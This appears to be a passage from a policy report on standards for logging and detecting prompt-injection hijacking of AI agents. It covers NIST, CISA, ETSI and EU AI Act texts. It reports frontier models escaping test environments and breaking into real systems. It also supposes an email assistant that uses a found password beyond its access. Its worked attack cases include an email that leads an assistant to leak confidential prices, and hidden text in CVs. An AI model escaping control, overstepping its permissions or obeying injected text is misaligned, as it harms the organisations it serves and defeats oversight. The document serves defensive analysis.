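| Incident reporting | Coordinate with outside providers | "Notify Government" | Existing incident response | Incident management plan | Serious incidents, usually within 15 days |

The May guidance comes closest to the trace proposed earlier. According to TechInformed, it advises operators to monitor everything an agent does, keep readable logs of tool use and log changes of identity and privilege. In one of its scenarios, an attacker takes over a minor tool connected to a purchasing agent and uses the agent's access to change contracts and approve payments. Ordinary logs are not enough in this case, because the agent acts under its own trusted identity and the audit log looks legitimate.

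The same agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. A company that followed this advice literally could not run the email assistant, because it opens confidential price agreements. One reason the agencies give for their caution is "the immaturity of relevant standards".

### NIST's programmes for agents

NIST has started several programmes on agent security since January 2026, most of which are still at the consultation or drafting stage. That month its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), published a request for information on securing agents against threats such as indirect prompt injection. The centre asked how to measure an agent's security and how to limit and monitor what an agent can reach. In February it launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative,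 which supports industry-led standards, open protocols, and research on agent security and identity. An auditor can't check compliance with either the request or the initiative.

The draft Cyber AI Profile has more substance. Megas and colleagues give each outcome in the Cybersecurity Framework, such as "networks and network services are monitored", a priority from 1 (highest) to 3 and add some considerations specific to AI. For securing AI systems, they give priority 1 to logging and to monitoring the environment in which the AI runs. They want logs to include detection thresholds, which an auditor needs to interpret an alarm, and they want companies to track versions and settings.

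Their advice on networks would have helped the company less in the supplier attack. They recommend monitoring AI traffic separately so that an investigator can tell whether a person or an AI system started an event. In the supplier attack, the assistant started both the mail search the employee wanted and the web fetch that leaked the prices. Separate monitoring would help an investigator trace the fetch to the assistant, but it would not show that an outsider's email had caused it.

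The more serious weakness is in combining evidence. For securing an AI system, the draft gives priority 3 to correlating information from several sources, with the comment "Standard cybersecurity practices apply", and it repeats the comment for the decision to declare an incident. But in the supplier attack, the mail filter, the proxy and the assistant's log each had part of the evidence, and standard practice gives a security team no way to link a tool call to the texts the model had read. The draft also treats monitoring outside AI providers as important but no different from monitoring other suppliers. A customer of a hosted agent such as Copilot would need the provider's trace, which few ordinary supplier contracts mention.

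Comments on the draft closed on 30 January 2026, and NIST planned a fuller public draft for later in the year. The next version could fix much of this by raising the priority of correlation and specifying which records to link.

NIST's other route is SP 800-53, the catalogue of security controls that US federal agencies have to use. An overlay adapts the catalogue to one kind of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists five planned use cases, including single agents and groups of agents. When NIST renamed the project from COSAiS to COSIS on 20 October 2026, the only outline on the project page was one for predictive AI, dated January, and there was no draft for agents.

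The agent overlays may matter more than the profile once they exist. Many SP 800-53 controls leave a value for the organisation to set, such as how long to keep audit records, and an overlay can supply that value. An agent overlay could therefore set a retention period for traces, or a limit on the share of harmless tasks that false alarms interrupt, within a system that federal auditors already use.

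The newest document is a draft of the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, which NIST (2026) released on 9 December to succeed its AI Risk Management Framework. The framework organises risk management under four headings (govern, map, measure and manage), so it is better suited to deciding who is responsible for an agent than to setting a detection rate. The draft taxonomy of attacks (SP 2400-102) and Booth's tenets for agent identity supply terms and design principles for use in a detection standard.

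### Why the October 2026 practices leave out hijacking

The October practices respond to a different problem. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that during the summer, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others escaped from test environments and broke into real organisations' systems. NIST, NSA and CISA therefore wrote the practices mainly for companies that train or evaluate very capable agents.

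Their central term is the "SI control incident", in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. An action is uninstructed only if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed it. Under a footnote, actions that result from a prompt injection count as instructed, so the agencies do not treat them as the primary cause of a control incident. If the assistant sends out the price agreement because of email B, the attacker instructed it, but the same action with no attacker involved could be a control incident.

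The distinction makes sense for the agencies' purpose, because a company investigating why its model ignored its limits needs to separate the model's own behaviour from an outsider's commands. But it excludes failed attacks as well as successful ones. The agencies define a near-miss as an event that could have become a control incident. An injection that the agent ignored would not qualify, because even a successful injection would not have been a control incident.

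The boundary is also unclear when an attacker states only a goal and the agent works out the steps, a possibility Greshake and colleagues raised in 2023. Suppose email B asks for the prices, and the assistant, which lacks access to the file, finds a colleague's password in an old message and uses it. Nobody directed it to use the password, so one company could classify the action as uninstructed under the main definition, while another could classify it as instructed under the footnote because it resulted from an injection.

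Hijackings are left to ordinary cybersecurity rules. A second footnote quotes the US statutory definition of a cybersecurity incident, which covers an event that, without lawful authority, "actually or imminently jeopardizes" the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information, as well as violations of security policy. The supplier attack clearly fits, because confidential prices reached an outsider. A US federal agency would have to report it under the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014. In the EU, a company generally has 72 hours to report a breach of personal data. This deadline would apply to an attack like ShadowLeak if it took a real employee's name and address, but not to one that took only a supplier's prices.

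The harm triggers these rules. They do not require the company to keep email B, its provenance label or the arguments of the web fetch, or to report whether the cause was a hijacked agent or a stolen password. Regulators could receive hundreds of such reports and still not know how many involved hijackings, which is one reason nobody has a reliable base rate for company email.

Much of the October advice would also help against hijacking. The agencies recommend giving agents only the access their tasks need, stating the bounds of each task, sending network traffic through a monitored gateway, building a way to stop an agent quickly, and using outside auditors. Johnson notes that they caution against relying solely on other AI systems as monitors, which companies often do because people can't read that much data. A company could adopt all of this for the email assistant and count injections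 as incidents too. When an alarm goes off, the company has to do the trace first, because nobody yet knows whether an attacker was involved.

### CISA's December guidance on agentic intrusions

*Agentic intrusion* could mean a break-in by an AI agent or into one. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) concerns attacks by agents. Attackers are using software such as ARTEX and PentAGI, in which language models automate the stages of an intrusion. CISA has responded to many cases at federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure organisations.

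According to CISA, these tools make attacks faster and more numerous but do not change the methods or the weaknesses they exploit. It therefore advises defenders to look for bursts of activity, disabled security tools and unusual outgoing traffic. These signs would not reliably expose the supplier attack, which consists of one file search and one web fetch by a program that makes such requests all day. The advice on least privilege and on copying logs to a separate, protected system also applies to attacks on agents. But a company should not count compliance with this alert as protection for its own agents.

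### European and international texts

In January 2026, ETSI published EN 304 223, a European Standard developed from TS 104 223. Its 13 principles cover an AI system from design to disposal, and it lists indirect prompt injection among the threats that distinguish AI from other software. Much of it uses "shall", which marks a requirement in a standard, so an auditor can check whether a company logs system and user actions, tests the system before release and restricts its permissions.

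EN 304 223 requires user and system actions to be logged, but does not specify what each record must contain. A company that recorded "employee requested summary" and "assistant fetched web page" would have logged one of each, but the trace would contain neither the web address nor the email that supplied it. ETSI recommends analysing the logs for security breaches, using the word "should", but does not require it. EN 304 223 would be a good base for a detection standard, which could add the missing fields and test results and reuse the rest.

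ISO/IEC 27090, which reached the draft international standard stage in 2025, gives guidance on security threats to AI systems, including how to detect and mitigate them. It can help a company choose controls, but it contains no requirements for a certifier to test against. A separate ISO/IEC project, 24970, covers logging by AI systems and may be the better place to define a common trace format.

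*Agent Audit Trail*, an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) in 2026, proposes a common record for agents' actions, with entries linked in a hash chain. Anyone can submit an IETF draft, and it lapses after six months unless its author renews it. Such drafts are useful for comparing field names, but they have no standing until a working group adopts them and the IETF publishes the result. A detection standard should therefore copy any fields it needs instead of referring to the draft.

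The EU AI Act is legally binding, but its requirements in Articles 12 and 15 apply only to high-risk systems. These include software for screening job applicants but not, in most cases, an assistant that summarises mail. The Act would therefore cover hidden text in a CV, but probably not the supplier attack. An amendment in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

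Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires that a high-risk system "shall technically allow for the automatic recording of events". For most systems, it states the purposes of the logs, such as identifying risks and monitoring the system in use, but lets the provider choose the fields. For remote biometric identification, however, the log must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. Legislators can evidently specify fields for a particular type of system. Other articles require companies to keep logs for at least six months, slightly longer than the five months between Aim Labs' report of EchoLeak and its public disclosure.

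Article 15 requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" several kinds of attack. These include poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model err. The article doesn't name prompt injection, but a planted instruction is arguably such an input. The article also requires resilience against outsiders who try to alter a system's use or outputs. A false balance that redirects a payment would fit that wording as well as an explicit command does.

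The Act comes closest to a performance requirement in Article 9, which requires providers to test against metrics and thresholds that they choose themselves in advance. European standards could make that choice less arbitrary, because a company that follows a harmonised standard (one the EU has officially recognised for the purpose) is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. The Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write those standards, so complying with ETSI's text does not bring the same legal benefit.

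### Why detection rates are missing

Standards writers have had little agreement on what counts as an attack. The October practices count an injected action as instructed, Article 15 refers to inputs that cause mistakes, and the Cyber AI Profile to adversarial inputs. A detector could score 95% under one of these descriptions and 60% under another, depending on whether testers included false values, hidden keywords in CVs or attacks the agent ignored. NIST intends its draft taxonomy to give other standards a common language, but has not yet finished it.

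Shared test data is harder to arrange than shared terms. If a standards body publishes its attacks, vendors can train on them, and Liu found overlap between a detector's training data and public benchmarks. If the body keeps its attacks private, somebody has to pay for a laboratory and keep the collection current. Harmless data is just as necessary, and the most realistic source is companies' own mail and files, which they can't give to a laboratory.

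Models also change faster than standards. NIST held its first workshop on the Cyber AI Profile in April 2025, published a preliminary draft in December and planned the next draft for 2026. Between February and June 2026, Anthropic published attack results for Opus 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. A pass mark based on one year's attacks could be trivial for the next year's models, or impossible to meet if attackers improve faster than the models do.

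Responsibility is also divided. The model provider affects how often an injection succeeds, the tool supplier decides what text the tool returns, and the deploying company chooses the permissions and the alarm threshold. A vendor can't promise a detection rate for a configuration it hasn't tested, and its customers have no way to retrain the classifier. Article 15 places its duties on the provider of a high-risk system. This is simple to enforce, but the number of false alarms depends heavily on the customer's documents.

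Security standards outside AI have similar gaps. The payment card industry's security standard, PCI DSS, requires merchants to use intrusion detection or prevention but sets no detection rate. In 2007, NIST was still reporting that intrusion detection had no standard test method.

### Waiting for better evidence or setting a minimum now

The best argument for waiting is that a badly chosen pass mark could do harm. If a standard had set one for resisting AgentDojo's published attacks in early 2025, the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet could have earned a certificate despite its weakness against new attacks, and buyers might have given it more access. A fixed test also rewards vendors for recognising the attacks in it, and a pass mark is slow to remove from contracts and procurement rules once companies have spent money on meeting it.

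Complying with a standard could also be expensive. Full traces contain private mail and confidential files, which are a burden for a small company to protect. If a standards body publishes its own definitions now and NIST settles on others, companies may have to keep two sets of records. The EU postponed its high-risk duties partly because the supporting standards were late, which suggests that even rules that are already law are hard to apply without agreed methods.

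But waiting won't produce the missing evidence. A company that keeps no traces today can't find out next year whether someone hijacked its agent, and estimating base rates or building realistic tests also requires such records. Under the EU's timetable, even recruitment software has a year before it must comply, and most office assistants will remain outside the high-risk rules after that. Meanwhile, companies are buying agents with access to mail and files, and they need terms to put in the contracts.

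The objections to a minimum standard are strong if it sets a pass mark, but much weaker if it requires companies to keep records, because the user's request, the texts the model read and the arguments of each call remain relevant whichever model the company uses. A standard could avoid most of the conflict over terms by citing dated versions of other documents and setting an early date for its own revision. Restricting access to the original text and keeping it for less time would reduce the risk to privacy.

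Requiring vendors to publish measured detection and false positive rates, with no pass mark, is a reasonable compromise. It would not set an arbitrary threshold, and buyers could refuse a product that performed badly. But a vendor could comply with a poor result or choose easy attacks, and rates from different tests can't be compared. Vendors would therefore need to run at least part of the test on the same private attacks. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute already have the full data from the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, so they could start with a selection of attacks from it.
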